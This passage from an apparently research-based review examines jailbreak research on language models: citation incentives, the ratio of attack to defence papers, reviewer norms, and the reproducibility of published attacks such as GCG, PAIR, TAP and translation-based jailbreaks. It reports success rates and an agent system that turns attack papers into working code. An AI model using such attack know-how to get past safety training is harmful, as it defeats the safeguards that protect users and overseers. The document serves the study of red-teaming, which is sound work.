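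The combination of journals a paper cites is an indirect measure of its originality. A confused paper may cite an unusual combination, and an original one may draw on familiar sources. These errors should partly cancel out across a million articles, but the measure is too unreliable for judging a single paper.

The finding is mostly compatible with the idea that researchers name new attacks to gain citations, because an attack can seem new without being novel by Wang and colleagues' measure. A conference reviewer might accept a renamed variant of GCG as novel, but its reference list probably looks like that of every other jailbreak paper, so it would be conventional by that measure. If their result holds for AI safety, the quickest way to gain citations would be to produce work that is new enough to publish but familiar enough for other researchers to place immediately. This would naturally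 lead to many small variations on known attacks.

It is too early to check this for jailbreaks. The GCG preprint dates from July 2023, so no paper that builds on it is five years old yet, let alone nine. A highly original defence from 2024 could have few citations now and still turn out to be important. But AI research moves much faster than most of the disciplines in the 2001 sample, and Chu and Evans found that papers that succeed in large fields tend to do so quickly. A defence designed for today's models may also be obsolete before researchers recognise its value.

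### What would a direct test look like?

None of these studies compares citations for new jailbreak attacks with citations for defences and replications. They therefore give only partial support, by analogy, to the central claim that citations push people towards naming new attacks.

A direct test would start with a large set of jailbreak papers, including preprints, sorted by whether their main contribution is a new attack, a defence, a replication or a benchmark. Iyer and colleagues have already recorded which papers introduced an attack and when. Someone would have to add the defences and replications, and have several people sort a sample independently, since many papers propose both an attack and a defence. For each paper, the test would also need monthly citations excluding self-citations, the authors' h-indexes on the day of release, whether code is available, and any coverage by the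 press or major labs.

The most informative comparison would be between attack and defence papers by the same authors. If a team published an attack in March and a defence in September, its reputation would be nearly the same for both, so fame would be unlikely to explain a consistent citation gap across many teams. The papers could still differ in quality. Researchers could partly control for this by asking experts to rate the papers with the names removed, though the NeurIPS experiment suggests that such ratings would be noisy. They should compare medians or ranks as well as averages, because one paper like GCG could make attacks look far more rewarding than the typical attack is.

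Papers are also cited for different reasons. An attack may receive hundreds of citations from papers that use it as a baseline, while a defence receives fewer from people who have adopted it. Reading a sample of the citing papers, as Serra-Garcia and Gneezy did, would show how often this happens.

Even a large gap in citations between attack and defence papers would not prove that researchers respond to it. Some may work on attacks because they enjoy the work, or because an attack takes less time and computing power than a defence. To find out, someone would need to ask researchers which projects they considered and dropped, and how many citations they expected from each.

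## Do attack papers outnumber defence papers, and why?

If researchers gain more from publishing attacks than defences, there should be more attack papers. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) checked this using the bibliographies of 16 SoK papers on AI security and privacy. The bibliographies listed 644 different attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1.

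Only one of the 16 SoKs is about jailbreaks, so the ratio describes AI security as a whole. The other 15 cover topics such as tiny changes to an image that make a model misidentify it, model theft, and membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data).

Zhang labelled the cited papers by hand, using each paper's title and the SoK's description of it, then the abstract if the label was still unclear. An attack paper's main contribution was finding, demonstrating, improving or evaluating a way to exploit a weakness. A defence paper mainly offered a way to prevent, detect, reduce or rule out such attacks. Zhang left out surveys, benchmarks, datasets and papers with no dominant contribution. Some labels are debatable. For example, tools that help people evade facial recognition count as attacks because they defeat an AI system, although many people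 would use them to protect their privacy.

### How much depends on a few bibliographies?

Zhang also published the counts for each SoK, so readers can recalculate the ratio with some SoKs left out. In every row of this table except the first, a paper counts once for each SoK that cites it.

| Bibliographies included | Attack | Defence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16, duplicates removed | 644 | 518 | 1.24 |
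| All 16, duplicates kept | 787 | 563 | 1.40 |
| Without the SoK on black-box attacks | 615 | 558 | 1.10 |
| Without the SoK on certified robustness | 768 | 401 | 1.92 |
| Without either of those two | 596 | 396 | 1.51 |

The SoK on black-box attacks cites 172 attack papers and only five defence papers. The SoK on certified robustness, which covers mathematical proofs that small changes to an input cannot alter a model's answer, cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. Leaving out the first would cut the overall lead of attack papers from 40% to 10%, while leaving out the second would raise it to 92%. Swapping the attack and defence labels in the SoK on facial recognition would have a smaller effect, cutting the lead to 26%.

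The typical SoK leans further towards attacks than the 1.24 figure suggests. The median ratio of attack to defence papers is about 1.8, and 12 of the 16 SoKs cite more attack papers than defence papers (Zhang's text gives 11, but the published counts show 12).

Removing duplicates cuts the attack citations by 18% and the defence citations by 8%, so the SoKs overlap more in the attack papers they cite than in the defence papers. This fits the earlier evidence that a few attacks get much of the attention, although some of the overlap arises because two of the SoKs cover nearly the same type of attack.

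A bigger problem is that each SoK cites only papers relevant to its topic, so the bibliographies together don't cover the whole field. Zhang points out that the five most attack-heavy SoKs are each about a particular kind of attack, while three of the defence-heavy ones are about defensive methods. The overall ratio therefore depends on which topics happen to have SoKs. Two more bibliographies like the one on certified robustness would put defence ahead, by 887 to 825. Zhang acknowledges that the counts reflect how SoK authors portray the field, and suggests classifying papers from a large bibliographic database instead.

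Zhang added a second sample of surveys from outside the SoK format. The text describes 21 surveys, but the published list has 24, three of which have a count for defence papers only. Fifteen have a ratio, averaging 2.15 attack papers per defence paper. But averaging ratios exaggerates attack's lead. If one survey cites four attack papers and one defence paper, and another cites the reverse, the totals are equal but the average ratio is 2.13. Adding up the papers in the 15 surveys gives 627 on attack and 374 on defence, or 1.68 to 1. Another survey, on making models forget some of their training data, cites 14 attack papers and 68 defence papers, but Zhang did not calculate a ratio for it. Including it lowers the combined ratio to 1.45.

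The SoK bibliographies also show roughly how the numbers changed over time. They list few papers of either kind from before 2016. Attack papers then came to outnumber defence papers, and the gap was widest in 2021. It narrowed after 2022, but Zhang warns against reading this as a recovery in defence research, because a SoK takes a long time to write and publish and so misses recent work. Most jailbreak research dates from after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, the period these bibliographies cover worst.

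### The ratio for language models

Four of Zhang's surveys are about language models. Together they cite 156 attack papers and 86 defence papers, a ratio of 1.81 to 1, though some papers probably appear in more than one survey. Three of the four cite more attack papers than defence papers. The most lopsided cites 41 attack papers and eight defence papers, and without it the overall ratio falls to 1.47 to 1. The fourth, the SoK on jailbreak guardrails, cites more defence papers (58) than attack papers (35), as one would expect from its topic.

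*SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (2026) comes closer to a full count because it searched for both attacks and defences. The search covered work from 2022 to August 2026, using six academic search services and the proceedings of major conferences. It found 271 candidates related to attacks and 88 related to defences, about three to one. Screening left 116 distinct attacks and 63 distinct defences, or 1.84 to 1.

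The number of candidates fell by 57% for attacks and 28% for defences, possibly because more of the attacks were variations on each other. That would fit the evidence on renamed attacks, but irrelevant search results could have had the same effect. The search terms may also have favoured attacks. They included "jailbreak defense", but also terms for attacks that poison an AI agent's memory or tools.

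The papers that Iyer and colleagues analysed can't show whether attack papers outnumber defence papers, because they come from a database that focuses on attacks and vulnerabilities. The best available estimate for jailbreaks is therefore a little under two attack papers for every defence paper, though this is very uncertain. That is a clear lead for attacks, but defence still gets considerable attention.

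### Security conferences and AI conferences

Attack papers outnumber defence papers by a much higher ratio at security conferences than at AI conferences. Zhang's SoK bibliographies include 189 attack papers and 90 defence papers from security venues, a ratio of 2.10, and 332 attack papers and 297 defence papers from AI venues, a ratio of 1.12. Among preprints and papers from other venues, defence papers slightly outnumber attack papers, 131 to 123.

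The four leading security conferences all published more attack papers than defence papers, with attack-to-defence ratios from 1.95 at ACM CCS to 3.50 at USENIX Security. The best-known general machine-learning conferences published more defence papers than attack papers, with ratios of 0.82 at NeurIPS, 0.84 at ICML and 0.95 at ICLR. Computer vision conferences were the exception among AI venues, with a ratio of 4.64 at CVPR, the largest of them, and higher ratios at two others.

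*Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), an older survey, found a similar split within AI. It covered more than 400 papers from six leading conferences over three years. About 74% of the papers at machine-learning conferences dealt with defence, compared with 40% at vision conferences. Since the survey looked at what the conferences published, the split is probably not just a result of Zhang's choice of SoKs.

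*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) counted papers on evasion attacks, which alter an input so that a model gets it wrong, at two major security conferences in 2023. It found 21 attack papers and four defence papers, the most lopsided count for security conferences. The sample is small and covers only one year, but the imbalance is in the same direction as in Zhang's figures.

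Zhang suggests that security conferences have a publication norm favouring attacks. The counts alone can't show this, because they leave out rejected papers. If researchers submit attacks to security conferences and defences to machine-learning conferences, the same split would appear even if reviewers treated both equally. The SoK on certified robustness may also account for much of the balance at AI venues, since its 162 defence papers make up a large part of the total and such mathematical work often appears at machine-learning conferences.

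### One success against many tests

Zhang proposes several reasons why attacks might be easier to publish. The most basic is that attack and defence papers have to prove different things. An attack can succeed by breaking one version of one model under favourable conditions. Reviewers expect a defence to work for many models and against many attacks, including attacks designed to beat it, without making the model much slower or less useful. Eykholt and colleagues describe the same contrast in logical terms, where an attack has to satisfy "there exists" and a defence has to satisfy "for all".

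Some arithmetic shows how demanding the second standard is. Suppose a defence has a 95% chance of surviving each of 20 attacks, and the outcomes are independent. Its chance of surviving all of them is:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

If test results are independent, a defence with a 95% chance of stopping each of 20 attacks would fail against at least one of them almost two times out of three. To have a 90% chance of stopping all 20, it would need a 99.5% chance against each. Attackers have better odds because one successful attack is enough for a paper. Someone who tries 20 independent ideas, each with a 5% chance of working, has a 64% chance that at least one will work.

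Real attacks are not independent. A defence that stops GCG will probably stop its close relatives too, so the chance of surviving 20 similar attacks could be much closer to 95% than to 36%. Adaptive attacks lower that chance. For example, Kim and colleagues' "purple" models resisted familiar strings but failed against new ones made for them.

This difference would produce more attack papers even if reviewers were perfectly fair. Eykholt and colleagues think reviewers often demand too much of defences. They argue that a model is usually one part of a larger system with other protections, so a defence can be useful if it slows attackers down or makes them easier to detect.

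Eykholt and colleagues give two examples of defences that ICLR rejected in 2020. One reviewer believed that the defence only made attacks harder to design and did not give the model "real robustness". The other told the authors to test their defence against adaptive attacks. The authors replied that they had already done so and asked how to design a stronger attack, but got no answer. Eykholt and colleagues take no position on whether either defence worked, and two cases chosen to illustrate an argument can't show how common such reviews are.

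The attitude also exists in hardware research. The blog Computer Architecture Today describes a type of reviewer who sees "no point in publishing a defense with a weakness". It replies that most defence papers only try to make attacks harder, so reviewers should compare a defence with the best existing one instead of with perfect security.

Reviewers have good reason to be suspicious, though. Eykholt and colleagues recount how an influential 2018 paper by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that most proposed defences against evasion attacks worked by hiding the gradient, the mathematical signal that automated attacks follow. This left the underlying weakness in place, and attackers could easily get around the defences. A reviewer who remembers this may reasonably doubt the next defence that seems to work, and authors have only a short time to run new tests before the conference decides.

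### New targets, higher costs and private defences

Another of Zhang's explanations is that each new model lets researchers apply a known technique to a new target and present the result as a new finding. Zhang cites a SoK on membership inference, which describes "a surge in research" after the release of OpenAI's GPT models, much of it with weak evaluations. Early attacks on Llama 2 showed that the same opportunity exists for jailbreaks. New models need defending too, but an outside researcher can attack a commercial model by sending it messages, whereas only the company can retrain it.

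Defences can also take more resources to build than attacks. Zhang gives the example of side-channel attacks, which infer a model's contents from physical signals such as a chip's power use. Researchers can mount these attacks with ordinary laboratory equipment, but preventing them may mean redesigning the hardware. A defence can also interfere with other protections, for instance by making a model more robust but less private, so researchers have to test for those side effects too. For jailbreaks, the difference in resources probably varies a lot, because adding a filter to a model's output may take few, while safety training for a large model takes many.

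Zhang also argues that defences have less lasting prestige. A defence looks like a failed temporary fix once a new attack breaks it, while an attack can still count as a discovery about how models work after developers patch against it. This seems plausible, and GCG, for example, has stayed popular for longer than the models it first broke. But Zhang does not measure prestige, and the SoK on certified robustness shows that some lines of defence research have also attracted a large following.

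The final explanation is secrecy. Companies have a strong interest in protecting their models but little reason to publish how they do it. Zhang cites a SoK on stealing models from phones and other devices, whose authors were "not aware of industry defense solutions" for several types of attack. Companies may have such solutions without outsiders knowing.

Unlike the other causes, secrecy affects what gets published more than what gets done. Attack papers could outnumber defence papers even if people working on AI security across companies and universities spent most of their time on defence. The ratio is therefore a poor guide to how well protected deployed models are, though a better one to how much outsiders can learn about defence from the literature, which matters to anyone who wants to build on or check earlier work.

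Zhang did not test any of these explanations, which rest on reasoning and on remarks in the SoKs. Each would produce roughly the same lopsided count. Zhang also does not claim that there should be as many defence papers as attack papers. Whether the current balance is a mistake depends on what another attack paper would add. The explanations that involve reviewers are easier to investigate, since researchers have interviewed reviewers and analysed their scores.

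### What security reviewers look for

*Flawed, but like democracy we don't have a better system*, by Soneji, Kokulu and colleagues, reports interviews from 2019 and 2020 with 21 people who had reviewed papers for the leading security conferences. When asked how they evaluate a paper, 19 mentioned novelty and nine mentioned correctness, the next most common answer. Replicating earlier work was not among the 16 criteria they named.

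Most security reviewers didn't mention correctness, but they may still care about it. The question was open-ended, and people may leave out a criterion that seems too obvious to state. The reviewers also used "novelty" broadly. Some meant a new problem or method, while others meant a new insight or an advance over earlier work. A defence could meet any of these definitions, as could a replication that revealed something unexpected, but a replication that only confirmed an earlier result would struggle to.

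The reviewers were more specific about what was wrong with papers than about what was right. They named 52 "red flags" that could lead to rejection, including incremental work, trivial advances, insufficient experiments and hiding details needed to reproduce the results. One reviewer said that reviewers sometimes look for reasons to reject because the conferences accept so few papers. That habit would particularly hurt defence papers, because no finite set of experiments rules out every attack, and a reviewer can always name another one that the authors should have tested.

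Another interviewee described the security community as driven by impact and hype. No interviewee came closer to saying that publicity affects which papers are accepted, but this is one person's opinion.

### How much does novelty matter in machine learning?

ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers. This makes it the best place to study what machine-learning reviewers reward. Reviewers give each paper an overall rating and separate scores for soundness, presentation and contribution.

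*Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) analysed 75,859 reviews from ICLR 2026 to see whether the contribution, soundness or presentation score best predicted the overall rating. It measured how much each score improved the prediction, averaged over every order in which the scores could be added. Contribution accounted for 47% of the total improvement, followed by soundness and then presentation. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) also found that the overall rating correlated most strongly with contribution, followed by soundness.

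Each score also had a larger effect on the overall rating when the other two were high. Raising one score by a point then added about 1.2 points to the overall rating, on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with only about 0.4 when the other two were low. If this pattern reflects how reviewers think, making a replication more rigorous will raise its rating only slightly as long as reviewers see it as a small contribution.

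However, a reviewer could consider a careful replication or a practical defence an important contribution even if it isn't novel. In 2022 and 2023, ICLR asked about novelty more directly, with separate scores for "technical" and "empirical" novelty and significance. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (Liu and Zhai, 2026) used these scores to select papers that reviewers agreed were very high or very low in novelty. ICLR accepted the high-scoring papers and rejected the low-scoring ones in 93.5% of cases for technical novelty and 97% for empirical novelty.

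These percentages would be lower for ordinary papers, because Liu and Zhai deliberately chose extreme cases. They also found evidence that the novelty scores partly measure a paper's general quality. One automated system, which was supposed to compare each paper with related work, seemed good at predicting how novel reviewers would consider the paper. But its scores matched the reviewers' just as well when Liu and Zhai gave it a summary of work related to a different, randomly chosen paper. Its scores apparently reflected the paper's general quality, inferred from the title and abstract. Among accepted papers alone, they no longer correlated significantly with the reviewers' scores.

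Reviewers may therefore give a low novelty score to a paper they dislike for other reasons, so it is hard to tell how many papers ICLR rejects for lack of novelty. Authors' complaints are hard to interpret for the same reason, since a reviewer who says a replication or defence isn't new enough may also have other objections.

### Does a fashionable topic help?

Attacks might also benefit from belonging to a fast-moving topic. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, examined 50,289 ICLR submissions from 2021 to 2026. They found that a paper's topic helped predict its acceptance, even after accounting for reviewers' scores and the year. Among 2026 papers with an average score of about 5, acceptance rates typically differed by 6.2 percentage points between two topics.

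The ten fastest-growing topics, which included language model agents and reducing hallucinations, had an average acceptance rate of 40.5% in 2025. The average was about 27.5% for ten older topics whose growth had slowed or reversed. Reviewers also gave the growing topics higher scores, so the gap could partly reflect better papers.

Authors may respond to such differences in acceptance rates. One of the new topics was test-time scaling, which means giving a model more computing power while it works out an answer. ICLR accepted 56% of the 34 papers submitted on it in 2025. The next year it received 323, and the acceptance rate fell to 37.5%. Researchers may have rushed towards an easy route to publication, or they may have found the topic interesting. Xu and colleagues chose these topics because they had grown, so the data can't show that a high acceptance rate makes a topic grow.

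Even if new topics have an advantage, it may not favour jailbreak attacks over defences, because both belong to the same young field. Xu and colleagues did not compare the two. The comparison would be fairly easy with ICLR's records, which include rejected papers. Someone could sort the jailbreak submissions into attacks and defences, then check whether ICLR accepted them at different rates when their review scores were the same. Comparing the scores would also show whether reviewers rate defences lower.

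Acceptance is also associated with factors other than novelty and topic. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (Jung, Pyeon and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 28,000 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025 and found higher acceptance rates for papers that were written more clearly or submitted earlier. Quick, detailed replies to reviewers were also associated with higher acceptance rates, at least for papers with low or borderline scores. These are correlations, and authors with a strong paper may find it easier to write a good reply.

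The finding about replies could matter for defences. Authors usually have one or two weeks to respond to reviews. If a reviewer asks for results on one more model, attack researchers can often run the test in that time, while defence researchers may have to retrain a model or invent a new adaptive attack against their own work. Nobody has measured whether this leads conferences to reject defence papers, but it is a more specific explanation than a general preference for attacks, and researchers could check it by reading the published replies.

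### Replications and negative results

There is less evidence about how reviewers treat replications, and most of it comes from other branches of computing. *Revisiting the Replication Study Design Used in Computing Education Research* (2026) surveyed computing education researchers. Some said reviewers regard replications as lacking novelty, and one wrote that the main conferences "don't put much value on replication studies". Another said a reviewer had complained that the students in the replication were too different from those in the original study, even though the replication was meant to test a different group.

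Software engineers report similar problems. *On the Abolition of the "ICSE Paper"* (2026), which proposes changes to how the field's leading conference selects papers, discusses a survey on the future of software engineering in which many respondents said that the focus on novelty marginalizes replications. People who had struggled to publish a replication may have been more likely to raise the subject in both surveys, and neither survey compared acceptance rates.

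*Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024) argues that machine learning publishes almost only positive results. A negative result here means that an experiment failed to find a statistically significant effect, either because a new method was no better than existing ones or because an existing method did not perform as expected. In jailbreak research, examples would be a new attack that failed to beat GCG and a published attack that did not work when someone else tried it. If researchers rarely publish either kind, the literature will make attacks look more effective than they are. The paper argues for change but does not measure how often reviewers reject negative results.

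Security conferences sometimes reward people for assessing existing attacks instead of adding to them. In 2026, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, which organises known attacks and defences and tests a selection of them. The conference's published reasons for accepting it included its value as "a strong reference point for future work". But a SoK paper offers reviewers a new classification of the field, and this one also introduced a new evaluation framework. Reviewers would find neither in a paper that only reran someone else's attack and reported that it worked.

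## Can published attacks be reproduced?

Fang and colleagues reran 30 published jailbreak attacks in a paper at the ICML conference in 2026. Reviewers may see little value in a paper that only reruns old attacks, but this one also introduced Jailbreak Foundry, a system in which AI agents read a jailbreak paper and write code that carries out the attack. The agents took about 28 minutes per attack on average, so researchers no longer have to rebuild a published attack by hand to check it.

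Three agents share the work. A planner reads the paper and lists the attack's steps, prompts and settings. A coder writes a program from that list, consulting the original authors' code, if there is any, where the paper leaves something out. An auditor compares the program with the plan line by line and returns it for correction, up to a fixed number of times. The system then runs the attack and calculates a gap:

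Gap = reproduced ASR − published ASR

Fang and colleagues picked one published result for each attack, usually the one for the newest GPT model in the original paper's main table. They matched the original settings as closely as they could. For three attacks, they used GPT-4o as the judge in place of the original human judges.

### A small average gap

The mean absolute gap, which ignores direction, was 5.7 percentage points, and individual gaps ran from −16 to +20. The mean gap was only +0.26 points because positive and negative gaps largely cancelled out, so it does not show how closely each result was reproduced. The table shows five of the 30 attacks, including both extremes.

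| Attack | Published ASR | Reproduced ASR | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SATA-MLM | 68% | 88% | +20 |
| PAIR | 62% | 64% | +2 |
| GTA | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| TAP | 94% | 86% | −8 |
| ISA | 72% | 56% | −16 |

Eighteen gaps were no larger than 5 points, six were between 5 and 10, and six were larger than 10. (For three attacks, the gap that Fang and colleagues list does not match the two success rates beside it. Correcting these leaves the mean at +0.26 and raises the mean absolute gap to 5.9.)

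Chance could explain many of the smaller gaps. Suppose an attack has a true success rate of 80% and a team tests it on 50 randomly chosen requests. The standard error, a measure of how far the result typically strays by chance, is:

√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.057, or 5.7 points

A gap of 5 or 6 points is therefore weak evidence that anything went wrong, but gaps of 16 or 20 points are harder to attribute to chance. Fang and colleagues attribute the largest overshoot, for SATA-MLM, partly to their version retrying more persistently when the model refused. The agents had in effect built a stronger attack than the original, which also counts as a failure to reproduce it.

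The system tried to correct attacks that undershot their published rates, but not those that overshot them. When an attack fell more than 10 points short, another agent looked for the cause and patched the code, and the system kept the patch if the attack then did at least as well. The mean gap for the six attacks that went through this step shrank from −16.2 to −7.6 points. Without that improvement, the mean gap for all 30 attacks would have been about −1.5 points, which is still small. But revising the code until the success rate rises is a more forgiving test than settling the code in advance.

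Even so, these results suggest that authors don't routinely invent or inflate their numbers. If they did, most of the reproduced rates should have been lower than the published ones, but 14 were higher, 14 were lower and two were the same.

### Missing attacks

Fang and colleagues took the 30 attacks from 26 papers, and included only papers that reported results on AdvBench or a similar benchmark, JailbreakBench. They also limited the study to text attacks that do not need access to a model's gradients, which rules out GCG. AutoDAN is missing too, so the study covers neither of the two attacks researchers mention most.

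The main results include thirty reproduced attacks but no count of the papers that the agents tried and failed to turn into working code. Without that count, readers cannot use the results to estimate what share of jailbreak papers would reproduce. Papers that use a standard benchmark and describe their method clearly are probably easier to reproduce than most.

### What the authors' code adds

The original authors had released usable code for 22 of the 30 attacks. The mean gap for these was +2.0 points, compared with about −4.5 for the eight that the agents rebuilt from the papers' text alone. The two groups contain different attacks, so the difference could have causes other than the availability of code.

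Fang and colleagues tested this more directly by having the agents rebuild five attacks with and without the original code. The average ASR was 86.3% with the code and 66.5% without it, while the original papers reported an average of 77.0%. Access to the code raised the ASR of EquaCode, which uses a fairly simple template, by only 5.3 points, but it raised the ASR of GTA, an elaborate multi-turn attack, by 48.6 points. The team chose some of the five because they had shown the largest gains in the main experiment, so the average benefit for other attacks is probably smaller.

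The code mostly supplied details such as default settings, the format of a prompt or what to do after a refusal. Authors may leave these out because they seem too minor to mention, but GTA worked only about half the time without them and every time with them.

A failed reproduction can also be the fault of whoever attempted it. GTA's success rate fell from 100% to 46% when the team replaced the planner's language model with Kimi-K2.5, but it was 94% with no planner at all. The drop to 46% came from a bad plan, though someone who saw only that figure might have accused the original authors of exaggerating.

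### Does the code run?

Code helps only if other people can get it and run it. In Chu and colleagues' study, 87% of the safety benchmarks had accessible code, compared with 44% of the other safety papers. Two doctoral researchers, one junior and one senior, then independently tried to run each benchmark's example scripts. They allowed up to four hours for setup and debugging, and the testing took more than 220 person-hours.

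Of the 31 benchmarks, 12 (39%) ran without modification, nine ran after the testers fixed them, three never ran, and seven had no code to run. Twelve of the 31 were jailbreak benchmarks, and four of those ran unmodified. These counts use the better of the two testers' results, so a typical user might have more trouble. The most common problems were mismatched versions of software libraries and scripts with paths to folders that did not exist. Newer benchmarks were no more likely to run than older ones.

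Researchers who fix the same broken code in different ways may report results on the same benchmark that come from slightly different programs. OpenAI once changed its Python library in a way that broke older programs, and six of the 27 public repositories had not properly handled the change. One tester rewrote the broken parts to suit the new library, the other added code that made the old commands work, and both approaches succeeded.

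Chu and colleagues tested whether the scripts ran, which is an easier standard than reproducing the published results. They did not run code from the other papers, including the attack papers, so the share of attack code that works is unknown. *AdversariaLLM* (Beyer, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's software as fragmented and often buggy, and introduces a common toolbox with its own versions of twelve attacks. A bug in a popular attack's code could affect many papers, because other researchers reuse that code for baselines.

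### Which version of the model?

Even with working code, an attack can't be reproduced if nobody knows which model to run it on. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) checked 72 peer-reviewed papers from leading security and software engineering conferences for this problem and eight other pitfalls. Just over half of the papers were about the security or safety of language models, and the rest used the models for tasks such as finding software bugs. Two members of a 15-person team reviewed each paper.

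Every paper had at least one pitfall, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of those that the reviewers considered present or likely. The pitfalls include data leakage, where a model may have seen the test material during training, and relying on unchecked labels from a language model. Another, which affected 34 papers, is applying findings from one model to others without testing whether they hold.

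A pitfall is a reason to doubt a result but doesn't prove it wrong. Some pitfalls are hard to avoid, such as data leakage when a company won't disclose its training data. Model ambiguity, which means not giving enough detail to identify the exact model, is a large part of why every paper had at least one pitfall. It was present throughout 53 papers and in parts of nine more, and none of them discussed it.

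A name like "GPT-3.5 Turbo" covers several snapshots, or versions the developer released at different times. Evertz and colleagues gave each model they tested a secret key, told it to keep the key confidential, and made 1,000 attempts to extract it, using 16 kinds of attack that included jailbreaks and prompt injections. The attacks succeeded 4.63% of the time against the November 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.11% of the time against the January 2024 one. Two careful teams could therefore run the same attacks on "GPT-3.5 Turbo" and get success rates that differ by more than a factor of three. Differences between snapshots of other GPT models were smaller in absolute terms.

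With open models, the ambiguity often comes from quantization, which stores a model's parameters less precisely so that it needs less memory. Evertz and colleagues tested two 4-bit versions of CodeLlama 7B prepared by different distributors. The attacks succeeded 15.49% of the time against one and 58.16% against the other. Readers of a paper that gave only the model's name, size and level of quantization would not know which version had been tested.

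### Results that hold for one model

Even when a paper gives enough detail for others to reproduce its result, the result may hold for only one model. Fang and colleagues found many such cases when they tested attacks on ten models. TAP succeeded 86% of the time on GPT-4o when they matched the original settings, reasonably close to the published 94%, but it never succeeded on the newer GPT-5.1. EquaCode's success rate ranged from 2% on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 100% on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

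Twenty of the 30 attacks succeeded at least half the time on six or more of the ten models. But the average success rate varied widely by model. It was 78.8% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 29.5% on GPT-5.1 and 9.1% on GPT-OSS-120B, where half the attacks failed completely.

Later patches complicate comparisons between published and reproduced results. *JailbreakBench* (2024), which introduced the benchmark of that name, reports that GCG's success rate on GPT models dropped to about 5% after the release of the benchmark's collection of attack prompts, probably because of safety patches. Replications are easier to interpret when the models are the same age and their developers have not patched them.

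Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, came close to this ideal. They compared small models with the same training data and safety training but different random seeds, which set a model's initial parameters and the order in which it sees its training data. They sampled 20 responses from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and recorded how often the model failed to refuse.

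When two models shared the main stage of training and differed only in the seed for the later stage, which includes safety training, their results had a correlation of 0.984. The correlation fell to 0.811 when the seeds for the main stage differed. Part of the test used 91 attack templates, each combined with many requests. The same template was the most successful on both models in 67% of pairs that shared the main stage, but in only 27% of pairs with different main-stage seeds.

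Which attack appears "best" may therefore depend partly on luck, even in a sound experiment. General effectiveness carried over better between models. The best-performing tenth of prompts on one model worked only about 7% less often on a model with a different main-stage seed. Chang and colleagues used models with at most a billion parameters, so the effect could be weaker or stronger in the much larger models that companies deploy.

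Changing the judge can also have a large effect on measured success rates. *GuidedBench* (2025) used detailed scoring guidelines and a new set of questions, and found a success rate of about 30% for the best method, although reported rates for some methods had exceeded 90% on earlier benchmarks. Even the same judge may give different verdicts on the same response. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) reran four well-known attacks and had an automated judge assess each result ten times. When they counted only unanimous verdicts as successes, ASRs fell by 12 to 24 points. They conclude that published rates are inflated, but unanimity is a strict requirement. A response that the judge labels harmful 98% of the time has only an 82% chance of being labeled harmful ten times in a row. The test also used only ten requests.

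### Replications of named attacks

At least two papers check a specific claim about a named attack. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested the claim that GCG's strings transfer from one model to another. They generated new strings using three of the original combinations of source models, tried them on 13 open models, and measured how much the strings raised each model's ASR above its level without an attack. They also replaced the original word-matching judge with Llama Guard, a model trained to recognise harmful content.

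Meade and colleagues reproduced some of the original results, including the transfer to GPT-3.5, but found little transfer to GPT-4, which OpenAI might have patched by then. The evidence from open models was clearer. The strings did not raise the average attack success rate at all on three models whose safety training used feedback on preferred answers, and they did not transfer reliably between the smaller and larger Llama 2 chat models in either direction. Meade and colleagues stress that their results do not contradict Zou and colleagues' numbers, but the results do count against the broader belief that the strings transfer reliably to most models.

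Newer evidence supports this, although it comes from prompt injection. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), GCG strings made for a small Qwen model succeeded 25% to 36% of the time on a larger Qwen model, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) found that GCG also succeeds less often on larger open models. Besides reassessing GCG, that paper introduced a new variant, T-GCG.

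The other replication, *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024), checked a report that translating harmful requests into Scots Gaelic worked on GPT-4 43% of the time. The original paper had illustrated this with the beginning of an answer that seemed to give instructions for making a bomb. In the replication, GPT-4 did not refuse, but its complete answers were mostly empty or incoherent and contained no usable information about explosives. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) later found a similar pattern on three open models, where attacks in less common languages succeeded 96.0% of the time by keyword matching but 2.7% by a stricter judge.

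A looser definition of replication would add a few more papers. For example, *Escaping Alignment* (2026) studied Best-of-N, an attack that tries many random variations of a request until one works. Earlier work had reported that the attack's success rate follows a power law as the number of attempts grows, but *Escaping Alignment* found that it did not on mid-sized open models.

There seems to be no register of such studies, so the true number is probably higher than two. It would have to be far higher to cover the 1,133 attacks that Iyer and colleagues counted as new. Researchers rerun old attacks as baselines for new ones, but they have little reason to investigate when an old attack does worse than first reported, because a weak baseline makes the new attack look better.

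## Do success rates show that a new attack is better than an old one?

Papers that introduce a jailbreak attack usually justify it by reporting a higher attack success rate (ASR) than earlier attacks achieved. Even when other researchers can reproduce both rates under the papers' own settings, the comparison may not show which attack is better. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) explains why with an analogy from medicine. Comparing a 65% survival rate on a new treatment with a 40% rate on the standard one means little if doctors followed the first group for two years and the second for three.

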